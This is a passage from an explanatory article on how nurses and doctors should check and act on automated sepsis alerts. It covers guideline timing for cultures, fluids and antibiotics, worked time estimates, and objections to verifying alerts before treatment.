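| Give a large volume of fluid | Fluid in the lungs, especially with heart or kidney failure | After the check, if the doctor finds poor blood flow | At once, after a quick look for heart or kidney failure |

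The SCCM guideline supports this order. It lists blood cultures as soon as possible, ideally before antimicrobial drugs, and suggests measuring lactate even when sepsis is only possible. For patients in shock or with poor blood flow caused by sepsis, it suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for a 70 kg adult. It also advises clinicians to consider the individual patient when choosing the volume, so the quick look for kidney failure stays in the table even for a patient in shock. Adam Hart spotted his patient's dialysis catheter just by looking at her.

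The nurse has to examine the patient first to know which column applies. The guideline's signs of unstable shock include very low blood pressure, mottled or ashen skin, a fast pulse and confusion. She can see most of them from the end of the bed, without opening the alert's source data.

A short check usually fits within the deadlines, even if FDA is right that an emergency leaves no time for a full review. Suppose a nurse opens the alert after five minutes and checks it for another five. The doctor then takes 15 minutes to arrive and assess the patient, and preparing and starting the antibiotic takes 20. The patient receives the drug 45 minutes after the alert. Drawing blood cultures adds no delay if the nurse does it while waiting for the doctor.

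The deadline can change within minutes. When the surgical patient's alert arrived at 15:00, sepsis was only a possibility. If the surgeon agrees that the nurse's findings at 15:10 make it the most likely diagnosis, the patient should receive antibiotics by about 16:10. For the man with leukaemia, sepsis was still only a possibility after the examination, so his team had until about 14:00, three hours after his alert, to investigate before deciding on antibiotics. The woman with the badly placed blood pressure cuff needed no blood test.

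### Objections to checking first

Some doctors would argue for giving antibiotics immediately and verifying the alert afterwards. This is a reasonable policy for patients who are close to shock, but a poor one to apply to every alert. Under the guideline, clinicians should keep looking for other diagnoses and stop the drugs if they find one, so a patient without sepsis might receive only a dose or two. That would do less harm than a full course, which weakens the case for checking first. But someone has to return to stop the drugs, and a doctor who inherits the patient at night may be reluctant to cancel a colleague's prescription. Stopping the drugs also doesn't help a patient who has already received two litres of fluid, which nobody can remove quickly.

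Another objection is that a five-minute check usually takes longer on a busy ward. If nurses cannot start until another patient is safe, the delay might average 40 minutes. Under the starting assumptions, that would mean about 51 extra deaths per 100,000 flags instead of 6. The check therefore needs a time limit, such as 15 minutes, after which the software contacts a rapid response nurse.

The checks also take time from other patients. Spending five minutes on each of 100,000 flags takes more than 8,300 hours, or about 42 minutes of nursing for every true case. The estimates of deaths leave out any harm to patients who wait while their nurse checks someone else's false alert. Sending every alert to a rapid response team would relieve the bedside nurse, but at 12% accuracy, the team would answer about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. The team might be better used for alerts that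 the bedside nurse cannot reach in time or is unsure about.

The rule also depends on recognising shock, which can be difficult. Drugs for high blood pressure can keep the pulse slow, and a pressure of 105 may be dangerously low for someone whose usual reading is 160. A nurse who relied on a single cut-off would miss such a patient. Showing the patient's usual blood pressure beside the latest reading would help. If the nurse still can't decide, she should act as if the patient is in shock and call for help.

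Blood tests can cause harm when a hospital does enough of them. If staff took cultures from all 88,000 patients without sepsis and skin bacteria contaminated 2% of the samples, 1,760 patients would have a false positive result, and some would receive antibiotics for an infection they did not have. This is a good reason to let a nurse skip the cultures when her examination has fully explained the alert.
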